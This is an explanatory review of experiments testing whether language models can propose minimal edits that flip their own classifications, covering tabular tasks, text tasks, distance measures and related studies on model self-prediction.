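For Llama 70B on DiscrimEval, the flip rate fell from 94% to 53%. In the first preprint, the drop was nearly the same, from 90% to 47%. But for Llama 8B on FolkTexts, the flip rate rose from 20% to 72%. Across all models and tasks, Dehghanighobadi and colleagues give an average of 64%, compared with 69% for the unconstrained prompt. A plain average of the cells in their tables is lower for both prompts, at about 59% and 63%, but the gap is similar.

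The flip rates leave out requests that produced no usable edit. On FolkTexts, the two-step request reduced the share of usable edits from 100% to 26% for Mistral 7B and to 18% for Gemma 27B. Mistral's flip rate was 98% among its usable edits, so only about one request in four led to a valid edit, compared with more than nine in ten for the unconstrained prompt.

On DiscrimEval, the change in flip rate went together with the change in distance. Six models produced edits with both prompts:

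| Model | Flip rate, unconstrained | Flip rate, rationale-guided | Distance, unconstrained | Distance, rationale-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 56 | 44 | 63 | 34 |
| Llama 70B | 94 | 53 | 34 | 19 |
| Mistral 7B | 82 | 87 | 34 | 36 |
| Mistral 24B | 87 | 69 | 16 | 13 |
| Gemma 27B | 86 | 41 | 26 | 19 |
| R1 32B | 78 | 53 | 53 | 23 |

Five models made smaller edits and flipped their answers less often. The sixth, Mistral 7B, made slightly larger edits and flipped its answers slightly more often. With only 70 scenarios, the smaller changes could be due to chance, but the drops in flip rate for Llama 70B and Gemma 27B are far too large to be. On film reviews, the flip rate fell for all seven models, and five made smaller edits.

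Tweets are a partial exception. Gemma 27B's flip rate on tweets rose from 75% to 86% while its average distance fell from 67% to 48%, so edits can get closer to the original without becoming less reliable. Naming the important words first may have helped this model find better edits on this task.

The experiment can't show which part of the rationale-guided prompt caused the losses elsewhere. That prompt required the models to name their reasons and also to keep their changes minimal, a limit the unconstrained prompt didn't set. The models may have named the wrong words, or named the right ones and then changed them too little.

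## Edits checked against every possible input

Unlike the researchers who worked with text, Mayne and colleagues knew the closest valid edit for every input. When they asked only for an edit that would flip the answer, the models nearly always produced one, but it was much larger than necessary. When they asked for the smallest such edit, the models usually proposed one that was too small to change the answer.

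### Three small tables

The tasks are simplified versions of real prediction problems. In each one, the model reads two or four facts and chooses between two answers.

| Task | Question | Features | Possible inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Does this person earn more than $50,000 a year? | Age (17 to 96), education (24 levels) | 80 × 24 = 1,920 |
| House prices | Does this house cost more than $1,500,000? | Area (500 to 10,000 sq ft, in steps of 500), bedrooms (1 to 5), bathrooms (1 to 4), floors (1 to 4) | 20 × 5 × 4 × 4 = 1,600 |
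| Heart disease | Does this patient have heart disease? | Age (30 to 80, in steps of 5), sex, systolic blood pressure (110 to 180, in steps of 10), cholesterol (150 to 300, in steps of 15) | 11 × 2 × 8 × 11 = 1,936 |

The tables contain every combination of these values, including unlikely ones such as a 17-year-old with a doctorate. The researchers put each record into a written template, so the models read words rather than rows of numbers.

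They tested seven models, three of which were also in Dehghanighobadi's experiment: Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek's R1 32B. The other four were a 70B version of R1, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with its reasoning mode off, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3. The two R1 models and o3 are reasoning models.

Each model first classified every record. The researchers then continued each conversation in two ways. With the unconstrained prompt, they asked the model to revise the record so that it would have given the other answer. With the minimal prompt, they asked for "the smallest change necessary to change your decision" and said that "your revision should fall just the other side of your internal decision boundary". They also explained how they would measure the size of a change. Both prompts listed the permitted values of each feature and told the model to return only the revised record.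 The reasoning models could still work through the problem before replying, but the others had to answer at once.

Any edit that uses only permitted values produces a record already in the table, which the model has classified in a separate conversation. The researchers therefore looked up the answer instead of asking again, which is equivalent to re-testing in a fresh context. The lookup is slightly less reliable for o3, which runs only at a temperature of 1 and might have answered differently on a second try for a record near its decision boundary.

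### Measuring the overshoot

Gower's distance compares two records one feature at a time. It divides the difference in each feature by that feature's full range, then averages the results over all *p* features:

*d(x, x′)* = (1/*p*) × Σ |*xₖ* − *x′ₖ*| / (*maxₖ* − *minₖ*)

Education levels count by their position in the list, and a change of sex counts as a full 1. The distance is 0 between identical records and 1 between records at opposite extremes on every feature.

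Suppose a house has 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and three floors. Cutting the area to 9,500 square feet changes one of the four features by 500, and the range for area is 9,500, so the distance is (500/9,500)/4, or about 0.013. Removing a bedroom gives (1/4)/4, about 0.063, and removing a bathroom or a floor gives (1/3)/4, about 0.083. The 500-square-foot cut is therefore the smallest possible edit to this house.

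The excess distance is the proposed edit's distance minus the closest valid edit's distance. Suppose that a model prices this house above an invented threshold of $1,500,000, and that the closest edit to bring the price below it is a cut to 7,000 square feet, a distance of 0.079. If the model proposes 2,000 square feet and changes nothing else, the distance is 0.211 and the excess is 0.132. If it proposes the smallest house in the table, with 500 square feet and one of everything else, the distance is 0.917 and the excess is 0.838.

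A proposal of 9,500 square feet would be invalid. It would lower the model's flip rate but would not count toward the average excess distance, which Mayne and colleagues calculate over valid edits only.

They also report exact match, the percentage of all records for which the model proposed a closest valid edit. Edits that fail or change more than necessary lower this score. A model that could perfectly predict its own answers would score 100%.

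### Valid edits that go too far

Each cell below gives the flip rate in per cent, then the average excess distance of the valid edits.

| Model | Income, unconstrained | Houses, unconstrained | Heart, unconstrained | Income, minimal | Houses, minimal | Heart, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 99 / 0.150 | 100 / 0.316 | 100 / 0.191 | 50 / 0.015 | 15 / 0.013 | 32 / 0.010 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 / 0.139 | 100 / 0.409 | 100 / 0.295 | 15 / 0.031 | 10 / 0.010 | 25 / 0.011 |
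| R1 32B | 89 / 0.112 | 92 / 0.352 | 94 / 0.407 | 11 / 0.011 | 13 / 0.006 | 34 / 0.017 |
| R1 70B | 93 / 0.060 | 78 / 0.298 | 91 / 0.295 | 10 / 0.012 | 21 / 0.025 | 25 / 0.007 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 / 0.113 | 100 / 0.374 | 100 / 0.472 | 67 / 0.020 | 18 / 0.069 | 23 / 0.071 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99 / 0.151 | 100 / 0.376 | 100 / 0.342 | 52 / 0.026 | 19 / 0.047 | 19 / 0.005 |
| o3 | 100 / 0.163 | 100 / 0.419 | 100 / 0.499 | 50 / 0.018 | 40 / 0.015 | 32 / 0.021 |

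With the unconstrained prompt, five of the seven models proposed edits that flipped their answers at least 99% of the time on every task. The two R1 models did worse. On the income task, Llama 70B's edits worked 100% of the time and R1 32B's 89%, compared with 67% and 44% on the longer census descriptions in Dehghanighobadi's experiment. The models here had only age and education to change, and the prompt listed the permitted values.

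The edits were much larger than necessary. o3's average excess distances were 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease, where 0.50 is half the distance between opposite extremes of the table. Exact matches with the closest valid edit averaged 2.9% across all models and tasks, and nearly all of them were on income. On the two tasks with four features, no model found the closest valid edit in 200 tries.

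Many of the edits used extreme values. When o3 had to make a house cost more than $1,500,000, it returned the largest house in the table (10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors) in 46% of cases. On heart disease, 34% of its edits set every feature to its highest value or every feature to its lowest. The researchers didn't see this on income, perhaps because income does not always rise with age. The models favoured certain plausible profiles instead. For example, Llama often proposed someone aged between 30 and 50 with a bachelor's degree to get an answer above $50,000.

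The paper prints R1 70B's reasoning for one house, which had 8,000 square feet, one bedroom, four bathrooms and three floors. The model had priced it above $1,500,000 and had to bring it below. It considered cutting the area to 500 square feet, decided that this might be too extreme, and settled on 2,000. It then noted that bathrooms and floors also add to a price, and reduced both to two. At no point did it consider whether the smaller area would be enough. The edit's distance from the original is 0.41, and more than half of that comes from the bathrooms and the floor. (The appendix describes this as an attempt at a minimal edit, but the prompt printed with it is the unconstrained one.)

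The unconstrained prompt doesn't mention the size of the edit, so overshooting didn't violate the instructions. But a user who asks what would have changed the answer will probably use similar words. If the reply describes the largest house in the table, the user learns only that the model associates house size with price.

### Small edits that fail

With the minimal prompt, the average flip rate fell from 97.1% to 36.3% on income, from about 96% to 20% on house prices, and from about 98% to 27% on heart disease. So about four in five of the house edits that the model offered as the smallest would have left its answer unchanged.

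The edits that worked were much closer to the boundary than before. Their average excess distance was at most 0.031 for five of the models, though Claude's overshot by about 0.07 on two tasks. Exact matches rose to an average of 14.9%, and the highest rate was Gemma's 31.5% on income.

Dividing exact matches by flip rates gives the share of valid edits that were as small as possible. On house prices, this share ranges from 52% for Claude to 91% for R1 32B, but R1 32B produced a valid edit for only 13% of the houses.

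Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its performance, and no apparent benefit from reasoning. The table mostly supports them. Gemma, the smallest model with a published size, roughly matched o3 on income and heart disease. R1 70B, which DeepSeek trained from a Llama model of the same size, beat Llama 70B on house prices, did worse on income and tied on heart disease. But o3 flipped 40% of its answers on house prices, while no other model flipped more than 21%. It also had the highest average flip rate across the three tasks. This is some evidence that a stronger reasoning model can do better, although 40% is still poor.

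### Two rules that need no self-knowledge

A model could produce both patterns without any information about where its own boundary lies. In an invented example, a model prices every house of 5,500 square feet or more above $1,500,000 and every smaller house below that, regardless of the number of rooms and floors. This boundary splits the 1,600 houses in half.

One rule is to always propose the largest house in the table to raise the price, and the smallest to lower it. This works for every starting point (a flip rate of 100%), provided the model gives the largest house a high price and the smallest a low one. But the edits land far past the boundary, with an average excess distance of 0.49.

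The other rule is to move one step, which here means adding or removing 500 square feet. It succeeds only for houses of 5,000 or 5,500 square feet, a tenth of the table, because the rest are more than one step from the boundary. For the houses where it succeeds, one step is also the closest valid edit, so the average excess distance is zero. That average excludes the other 90% of edits because they failed.

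The table compares these rules, and a variant that moves four steps, with real results on house prices.

| Rule or model | Flip rate | Average excess distance | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the extreme corner | 100% | 0.49 | 0% |
| o3, unconstrained prompt | 100% | 0.42 | 0% |
| Move one step | 10% | 0 | 10% |
| Llama 70B, minimal prompt | 10% | 0.01 | 7% |
| Move four steps | 40% | 0.02 | 10% |
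| o3, minimal prompt | 40% | 0.01 | 24% |

The match is close, but it doesn't show that the models followed these rules. o3 chose the largest house less than half the time, and real boundaries depend on more than area. The comparison does show that neither a perfect flip rate nor a tiny excess distance is evidence of self-knowledge without the other, because a model could follow these rules knowing only that larger houses cost more.

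Mayne and colleagues explain the small excess distances in much the same way. They say the models made overly cautious edits, which crossed the boundary only when the original record was already near it. They also acknowledge that their measure ignores invalid edits, so it can't distinguish near misses from edits that were far off.

Exact match is harder to achieve with a fixed rule. In the invented example, any rule that moves the area by a fixed number of steps, up to ten, scores 10%, because only a tenth of the houses are that many steps from the boundary. o3 scored 24%, so it probably adjusted its edits to each house. But this doesn't prove that it had information about its own boundary. A model with accurate information about American house prices could estimate where $1,500,000 falls and aim just past that point. Its edits would often be right because its own answers relied on the same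 information. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by having a different model propose the edits and checking whether it did equally well, but the paper reports no such comparison.

### Other distances, wordings and temperatures

Mayne and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment to see whether the trade-off depended on their choices. They used only Llama 70B for the checks on distance and wording.

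The trade-off also appears under three other measures of distance. Two come from Wachter's paper and scale each feature by its usual spread instead of its full range. The third compares numerical representations of what the two records mean. With the unconstrained prompt, the flip rate was 100% and the average excess distance ranged from 0.10 to 0.58, depending on the measure. With the minimal prompt, the flip rate was 12% or 13%, and the excess distance fell to between 0.0001 and 0.13.

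There is an error somewhere in this check. The paper says it used the house prices task, but the row it includes for comparison, which uses Gower's distance, exactly matches Llama's income figures in the main results. Those figures are excess distances of 0.1393 with the unconstrained prompt and 0.0305 with the minimal one, and a flip rate of 15.21% with the minimal prompt. Llama's corresponding figures for house prices are 0.4092, 0.0099 and 10.31%. The conference proceedings version, which Mayne and colleagues published in November 2025, contains the same mismatch.

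Either the researchers copied the wrong row into the table, or they ran the whole check on income and mislabelled it. The other rows don't show which happened, because their flip rates of 12% and 13% lie between Llama's results on the two tasks. The conclusion holds either way, since the flip rate falls sharply whichever task was checked. But if the check was on income, it covers the two-feature task, where Llama's edits overshot least, and nobody has checked the other measures on house prices.

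To test whether the wording mattered, the researchers had o3 write twenty versions of each prompt and gave them to Llama for the house prices task. The results varied only slightly, and no version led to edits that were both valid and minimal. This rules out an unlucky choice of words but little else. For the unconstrained prompt, at least, the researchers told o3 to keep the original's order, its lists of permitted values and its ban on any text besides the revised record, so the twenty versions were paraphrases that gave Llama no room to reason before it answered.

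The check on temperature covered every model and task. At a temperature of 1, the average flip rates with the minimal prompt were 34% for income, 21% for house prices and 29% for heart disease, all within about two points of the main results. A few individual figures changed more. For example, Gemma's flip rate on income fell from 50% to 37%, and R1 32B's flip rate on house prices with the unconstrained prompt fell from 92% to 78%. The o3 figures did not change because o3 has no other temperature setting.

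These checks concern the measurement. The researchers also tested three possible causes of the failures: unstable answers, mistakes in calculating distance, and the models' inability to predict their own answers.

The tasks are artificial, but Mayne and colleagues argue that this strengthens the result, because models that can't find the boundary with two to four features and a list of permitted values should struggle even more with realistic records. This seems right for minimality, since every extra feature adds more ways to overshoot, but it is less clear for the flip rate. A film review has far more possible edits than a house with four features, but replacing a word like "awful" can reverse the review's meaning, while cutting 500 square feet from a house only changes its size.

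### Models newer than o3

Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment with models newer than o3 and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025. Several researchers have since studied related questions, but none measured self-proposed edits against a complete decision boundary.

The nearest follow-up, *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026), tested 18 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on nine kinds of question about their own behaviour. For one kind, the model writes an edit that should change its own output, and the researchers check whether it does. The size of the edit doesn't affect the score, so a model that always went to the extreme corner would do well.

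Zeng and colleagues' overall results suggest that newer models are still poor at predicting their own responses. They compared each model's predictions with those of a simple predictor that ignores the individual example and uses only the model's overall behaviour. A score of 0 means the model did no better than this predictor, and 1 is the maximum. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest average over the nine kinds of question, at 0.147. In one case, they added a short misleading statement to a maths problem whose answer is 623. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted that the addition would not change their answers, but GPT-5.5 then answered 622 in nine of ten trials, and Gemini did so in all ten.

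Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MACRO*, studied the trade-off between validity and minimality in small open models that edited sentences in seven languages. Because they worked with free text, they did not know the closest valid edits. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses tabular data and reaches a more favourable conclusion about self-explanations. But it tests whether a model's explanation helps predict its answers to similar records, not whether the model can propose an edit that flips its answer.

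The figures for the seven models may therefore be out of date. o3's lead on house prices suggests that later reasoning models would do better with the minimal prompt, but the weak results of the two R1 models are a reason for doubt. Repeating the tests would take little work by the standards of the field. The three tables require 5,456 classifications and twice as many edits, or about 16,400 short replies per model, and Mayne and colleagues have published their code.

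## Why the small edits fail

With the minimal prompt, most of the edits that models proposed left their answers unchanged. Mayne and colleagues considered three possible causes. A model's answers might vary so much that there is no fixed boundary between them to find. The model might be unable to work out which of several edits is the smallest. Or it might be poor at self-prediction (forecasting its own answer to an input it has not yet seen). A model must avoid all three problems to succeed, but it could still fail after avoiding them.

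### Unstable answers

A language model sometimes answers the same question differently when someone rewords it. If the boundary between its answers moved with every rewording, an edit could fail under one wording and work under another, and there would be no single closest valid edit.

To check this, Mayne and colleagues had o3 write 50 versions of the income question, with different introductions, structures and answer orders. They then mapped the boundary between Llama 3.3 70B's two answers under each version, at a temperature of 1 to make the answers vary more. The answers changed only in a narrow band around the boundary. Of the edits that had failed in the main experiment, 91.4% failed under all 50 versions.

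The other 8.6% would have worked under at least one version. Counting all of them as successes would raise Llama's flip rate on income with the minimal prompt only from 15.2% to about 22.5%, so instability can explain only a small part of the failures.

Unlike excess distance, this test also roughly shows where the failed edits landed. An edit inside the unstable band would probably have worked under at least one of the 50 versions, so most of the failed edits seem to have stopped short of the band.

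This check covered one model and the task with two features, so other boundaries may be less stable. Instability also matters more for exact match than for the flip rate, because the closest valid edit lies beside the boundary, where the answers do vary.

### Measuring distance

In the second test, the researchers gave each model a house and four alternatives, all picked at random, and asked which alternative was closest to the first house. The prompt explained Gower's distance and listed the range of each feature. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

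Over 1,000 trials, Gemma 2 27B chose correctly 58% of the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7 71%, and Llama 70B and GPT-4.1 72%. These four had to name a letter without any working. Among the reasoning models, R1 32B chose correctly about 99% of the time, R1 70B 99.8% and o3 100%.

On house prices, the three reasoning models also found the closest valid edit slightly more often than the rest (12% to 24% of the time, compared with 7% to 11%). But on income, the two R1 models had the lowest rates, at about 4%, and Gemma, the worst at measuring distance, had the highest. Measuring distance well may help a little, but it isn't enough for a model to reliably find the closest edit.

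More basically, an inability to measure distance wouldn't by itself explain why the minimal prompt mostly produced edits that didn't flip the answer. A model that could locate its boundary perfectly but couldn't measure distance would propose edits that flip its answer but go too far, or that change a feature that needs a larger change than another would.

### No sign of self-prediction

A model that doesn't know its boundary might still find it by considering several edits and predicting its answer to each. R1 70B writes out its reasoning, so Mayne and colleagues read 30 randomly chosen examples from the house prices task to see whether it did this.

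They found no explicit attempt in any of them to predict whether an edit would change the model's own answer. The model typically listed several candidate edits and calculated how far each was from the original, correctly in every case they reviewed. But it often referred to the decision boundary of some other model, which it had no way of examining, even though the prompt had asked about "your internal decision boundary".

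The sample is small, and finding no examples in 30 replies is compatible with self-prediction in up to about one in ten of the model's replies. Researchers also disagree about how fully written reasoning reflects the computation behind an answer, so R1 70B may have made predictions that it didn't write down. Only 21% of its edits to houses worked, so any such predictions weren't very accurate.

### A prompt that asks for self-prediction

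The model might simply not have thought of predicting its own answers. Mayne and colleagues therefore added a six-step procedure to the minimal prompt and tried it with R1 70B on house prices:

1. Propose an edited house.
2. Imagine seeing that house in a new conversation, and predict your answer.
3. Check whether the predicted answer differs from the original one.
4. If it does, try an edit closer to the original. If it doesn't, try one farther away.
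5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until you have evaluated at least five different edits.
6. Choose the closest edit that you predict will work.

They also told the model that this was a "self-modelling task" and that an independent instance of itself would judge the result.

This procedure should work well if the model's predictions are accurate. The table has 20 possible areas, so a model that changed only the area and halved the remaining range each time would need at most five predictions to find the smallest change that works.

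The flip rate rose from 21.4% to 23.3%, so the model's edits worked for about 30 more houses out of 1,600. The valid edits also overshot by slightly more, with their average excess distance rising from 0.025 to 0.033.

The researchers report that R1 70B followed the steps well and began to predict its own answers. But in most cases it still made general predictions about house prices, without taking into account that it would be the judge. They also noticed that its predictions were often wrong, but did not measure how often.

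In the one example of the reasoning printed in full, the model had to bring the price of a 10,000-square-foot house below $1,500,000. This is the same house as in the worked example of Gower's distance. The model considered cutting the area to 9,500 square feet or removing a bedroom, a bathroom or a floor. It gave the distance for the smaller area as 0.0526 instead of 0.013 because it did not divide by the number of features. It made the same mistake with the other three changes, so it still ranked all four correctly, with the cut in area as the smallest.

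The model then wrote, in predicting whether this cut would change its answer, that area is a significant factor and that losing 500 square feet "might be enough to tip the price below the threshold". It wrote that, according to its internal model, the smaller house would probably be priced below $1,500,000, and it chose that edit. The instructions required it to predict its answer for at least five edited houses, but it did so for only one.

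Mayne and colleagues don't report whether that edit would have worked. It would work only if the model's answer for a house with those rooms and floors changed somewhere between 9,500 and 10,000 square feet. Nothing in the reasoning suggests that it does, since the model never estimated what either house would cost.

It probably matters that the model chose the smallest available change first and then found a reason to think it would work. This is close to following a rule of always moving one step. One printed example can't show how common this is, but it does show that a model can write out a prediction of its own behavior without learning anything from it.

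### What reasoning adds

DeepSeek made R1 70B by training Llama 3.3 70B on reasoning written by its much larger R1 model, so comparing the two is the best available test of what reasoning adds. The table shows their results with the minimal prompt.

| Task | Flip rate, Llama 70B | Flip rate, R1 70B | Exact match, Llama 70B | Exact match, R1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 15.2% | 10.3% | 8.8% | 4.2% |
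| House prices | 10.3% | 21.4% | 7.3% | 13.2% |
| Heart disease | 25.3% | 25.5% | 10.9% | 17.3% |

R1 70B's flip rate averaged 19% over the three tasks, compared with 17% for Llama. But in the distance test, R1 70B got almost everything right, while Llama failed more than a quarter of the time. Reasoning seems to have fixed the model's arithmetic without helping it much to find the boundary. On heart disease, R1 70B's valid edits were more often the smallest possible, which better arithmetic should help with.

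Even in this comparison, added reasoning may not explain all of the improvement on house prices. DeepSeek's extra training may also have moved the model's boundary, and the task is easier for a model with more houses close to its boundary. R1 70B can also reason before it classifies a house, so to predict its answer it may have to predict the outcome of reasoning it hasn't done yet.

o3 had a higher average flip rate than either, but there was no version of it without reasoning to compare it with. It beat GPT-4.1, also from OpenAI, on house prices and heart disease, but the two models may differ in size, training data and much else. OpenAI also doesn't release o3's full reasoning, so outsiders can't check whether it predicts its own answers. Its lead could come from reasoning, from better knowledge of house prices or from something else.

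### Predicting the answer to a given edit

A model that proposes an edit has to find a candidate and predict how it would answer the edited version. Other researchers have since tested prediction alone by choosing the edit themselves and asking the model how the edit would affect its answer.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used prompts containing a hint. In some, a user described a dispute and said who they thought was in the wrong. In others, a multiple-choice question came with a cue such as a professor's supposed answer. After the model gave an answer that agreed with the hint, they asked whether removing the hint would change it. They had already measured the hint's effect by sampling the model ten times with the hint and ten times without it. For each model and type of prompt, they used 150 cases in which the hint had made a large difference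 and 150 in which it had made little or none.

Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered yes at least 99% of the time, whether or not the hint had mattered. Qwen3.5-397B, about 50 times larger, was biased towards no. It never answered yes about the disputes, and on the multiple-choice questions it answered yes in 19% of the cases where the hint had mattered and 1% of those where it hadn't. Both models answered without reasoning first, so the experiment doesn't show whether reasoning would have helped. Claude Opus 4.8 did better than either when given the same conversations, so they contained useful evidence that the two Qwen models did not use. It identified between 32% and 75% of the cases where the hint had mattered, depending on the Qwen model and the type of prompt, and wrongly answered yes in at most 12% of the others.

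Biases like these could produce both of the failures that Mayne and colleagues found. In the six-step procedure, a model that always expects its answer to flip would keep shrinking its edit until it reached the smallest possible change, while a model that never expects a flip would keep enlarging the edit until it reached an extreme. Nobody has measured R1 70B's bias in this way, but its reasoning about the 500-square-foot cut looks more like the first kind of mistake.

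In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) asked GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B for a different prediction. They gave each model 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's race and gender. They then asked the model to estimate what it would have answered without knowing those details, and compared the estimate with its actual answer when the details were left out.

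Answers were measured by the logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no". A difference of 1.34 on this scale moves a model from a 50% chance of "yes" to 79%. The table shows the average distance from the real answer to the version without race and gender.

| What the model had to do | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the full version normally | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Estimate its answer without race and gender | 5.46 | 9.24 |
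| Judge only a redacted copy in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Both models would have made better predictions by repeating their normal answers, even when they could see the redacted text and were told to think only about that text. When Christian and Mazor instead gave them the answer of a fresh copy that had seen only the redacted version, they mostly adopted it, and their predictions were much closer.

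These distances don't translate directly into flip rates, because a model that is already very confident can move a long way on this scale without changing its answer. The models may also have treated the request as an appeal for fairness, since it made them more inclined to say yes. But a lack of information doesn't easily explain the result for the redacted copy, because the model had the exact text it needed to judge. The rest of the conversation seems to have influenced its answer. The same could happen when a model tries to imagine seeing an edited house in a new conversation while the original house and its first answer are still in the context.

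### Knowledge of models in general

Some successful predictions may also depend little on self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured nine kinds of behaviour in models from six laboratories, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. One was how often a model gives up a correct answer when a user objects, a rate that varies by subject. They showed each model the exact test questions and asked it to predict its own rates. The correlation between predicted and actual rates averaged 0.24, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship.

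When Blandfort and Pawar asked the same models about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was 0.28, so the predictions were no worse when the question didn't mention the model itself. For DiscrimEval, where the conditions differ by the kind of decision and the person's demographic group, the correlation was 0.26 whether they asked about the model itself or about agents in general. After accounting for how other models behave, they found that self-predictions added a little information, but this could come from reading the questions well.

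Frontier models were not detectably better than smaller ones at predicting themselves, although the results were too uncertain to rule out a small improvement. Reasoning helped two of the three frontier models predict themselves, but it also improved their predictions about AI agents in general. This suggests that a stronger model could get better at proposing edits by learning how models usually answer, without learning anything specific to itself. o3's results on house prices would fit this explanation.

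Predicting rates over many questions, as in these experiments, is a different task from finding the point at which one answer changes. An older study tested something closer to the second task. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Laine and colleagues found several models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, to be fairly good at predicting their own outputs. But when two rules could apply equally well to a case, every model they tested was only slightly better than chance at predicting which rule it would use.

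*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* gives some contrary evidence. For every model tested, the explanations helped a second model predict the first one's answers to related records, and the researchers concluded that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacks. Both results could be true, because an explanation that a large area made a house expensive helps someone predict the answer for a much smaller house but doesn't show whether the answer changes at 7,000 square feet or 4,000.

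### The missing incentive

Mayne and colleagues suggest that models are poor at self-prediction because ordinary training never rewards it. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text, most of which is about the outside world. Later training rewards good answers, including correct solutions to problems that need long reasoning. Neither stage scores the model on how well it predicts its own answers in a separate conversation. They conclude that models probably need new training objectives to learn self-prediction. Blandfort and Pawar propose much the same explanation for their own results.

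This hypothesis is plausible, but neither team tested it directly. The evidence from the written reasoning comes from one model and one task, as do the results for the six-step prompt. If the hypothesis is right, rewarding accurate self-prediction should improve it, which training experiments can check.

The claim that ordinary training provides no incentive may also be too strong. A model that learns by attempting long tasks could benefit from knowing which steps it tends to get wrong, because it could then check them. Such training might teach it something about its abilities, but probably not the house price at which its answer changes.

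Christian and Mazor give a different reason to expect failure. They argue that a model can hardly simulate itself accurately, because a more capable model is also more complicated to simulate. This seems less convincing for the house prices task, where the model doesn't need a complete picture of itself to predict its answer. It can just judge the edited house as if it were new. The difficulty may be judging the edited house without being swayed by the original house, its first answer and the request for a small change. If so, a model might need to learn to ignore its context as much as it needs to learn about itself.

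## Ten models from 1 to 72 billion parameters

In the tabular experiment, Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and the quality of its edits. In September 2026, Kalyvas and colleagues reported nearly the opposite for text. They tested ten models and called size the strongest determinant of whether an edit works. Most of the improvement they found came below 8 billion parameters, while the smallest model of known size in the tabular experiment had 27 billion.

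### Two families, two tasks and three prompts

Four of the models are from Meta's Llama 3 family, with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The other six are from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, with 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion. Models within a family differ less in design and training than models from different companies, so comparing them shows the effect of size more clearly. All the models ran at a temperature of 0.

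In one task, the models label film reviews as positive or negative. The reviews come from the collection that Randl and colleagues cut into short excerpts in 2024, but here the models apparently read them whole. The paper doesn't give the number of reviews, but all its flip rates for this task are consistent with a total of 199.

In the other task, e-SNLI, the model judges, yes or no, whether a short paragraph implies a given statement, and it may edit only the paragraph. In both datasets, human annotators marked the words they considered evidence for the correct label.

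The procedure is the three-step test from 2024. What varies is how the researchers ask for the edit:

- With the baseline prompt, they tell the model that a text "was classified as" negative, for example, and ask for minimal changes so that "the classifier" would predict positive.
- With chat history, they ask for the edit in the conversation in which the model gave its first answer.
- With the rationale-guided prompt, the model lists the words that caused the label and then changes a minimal set of those words and nothing else.

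None of these corresponds to the unconstrained prompt in the other experiments, because the researchers always wanted a small edit.

### Closeness and human evidence

Closeness is the complement of edit distance, so an unchanged text scores 1. Kalyvas and colleagues also introduced a measure called Evidence-Supported Modification Precision (ESMP). They line up the original and the edited text and list every replacement, deletion and insertion. Then they count how many fall inside the words that annotators marked (true positives, *TP*) and how many fall outside (false positives, *FP*):

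ESMP = *TP* / (*TP* + *FP*)

The paper illustrates its prompts with a one-sentence review: "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience." In the baseline example, the model changes this to "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising." In the rationale-guided example, the model first lists "dull", "predictable", "failed" and "engage" as the words responsible. It then replaces only the first three, and the new review describes the movie as engaging and enjoyable and says it "managed to engage the audience".

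The baseline edit makes seven word-level changes to an eleven-word sentence, which gives a closeness of 0.36. The rationale-guided edit makes three, which gives 0.73. Suppose the annotators had marked "dull", "predictable" and "failed to engage" (these marks are invented). All three changes in the rationale-guided edit fall on marked words, so its ESMP is 1. The baseline edit also removes "the audience", so two of its seven changes fall outside the marks and its ESMP is 0.71.

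ESMP doesn't lower a model's score for leaving some of the evidence unchanged, because a small edit should leave most of it unchanged. But it compares the edit with what people consider evidence, which may differ from what the model used. If a model called a review positive only because the review mentioned a famous actor, and correctly changed the actor's name, its ESMP would probably be 0.

The scores are also hard to interpret without knowing what random edits would score. The smallest Llama had an ESMP of 0.33 on reviews with the baseline prompt, even though only 3% of its edits changed its answer. If annotators marked about a third of the words in a typical review, a model editing at random would score about the same.

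### Where the flip rate rises and where it stops

The table gives all the flip rates, in per cent.

| Model | Reviews, baseline | Reviews, chat history | Reviews, rationale-guided | e-SNLI, baseline | e-SNLI, chat history | e-SNLI, rationale-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 22.4 | 26.1 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3B | 43.7 | 47.7 | 46.2 | 20.7 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Llama 8B | 79.9 | 96.5 | 93.5 | 64.8 | 61.2 | 64.3 |
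| Llama 70B | 82.4 | 96.0 | 89.4 | 87.2 | 90.9 | 87.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 16.6 | 9.0 | 11.6 | 52.8 | 46.0 | 55.4 |
| Qwen 3B | 21.6 | 28.1 | 28.6 | 55.4 | 65.4 | 71.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 64.8 | 75.4 | 80.9 | 80.0 | 87.1 | 85.4 |
| Qwen 14B | 80.9 | 85.9 | 73.9 | 84.4 | 91.7 | 83.8 |
| Qwen 32B | 92.0 | 93.5 | 82.4 | 94.7 | 96.1 | 90.3 |
| Qwen 72B | 94.0 | 84.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.2 | 92.0 |

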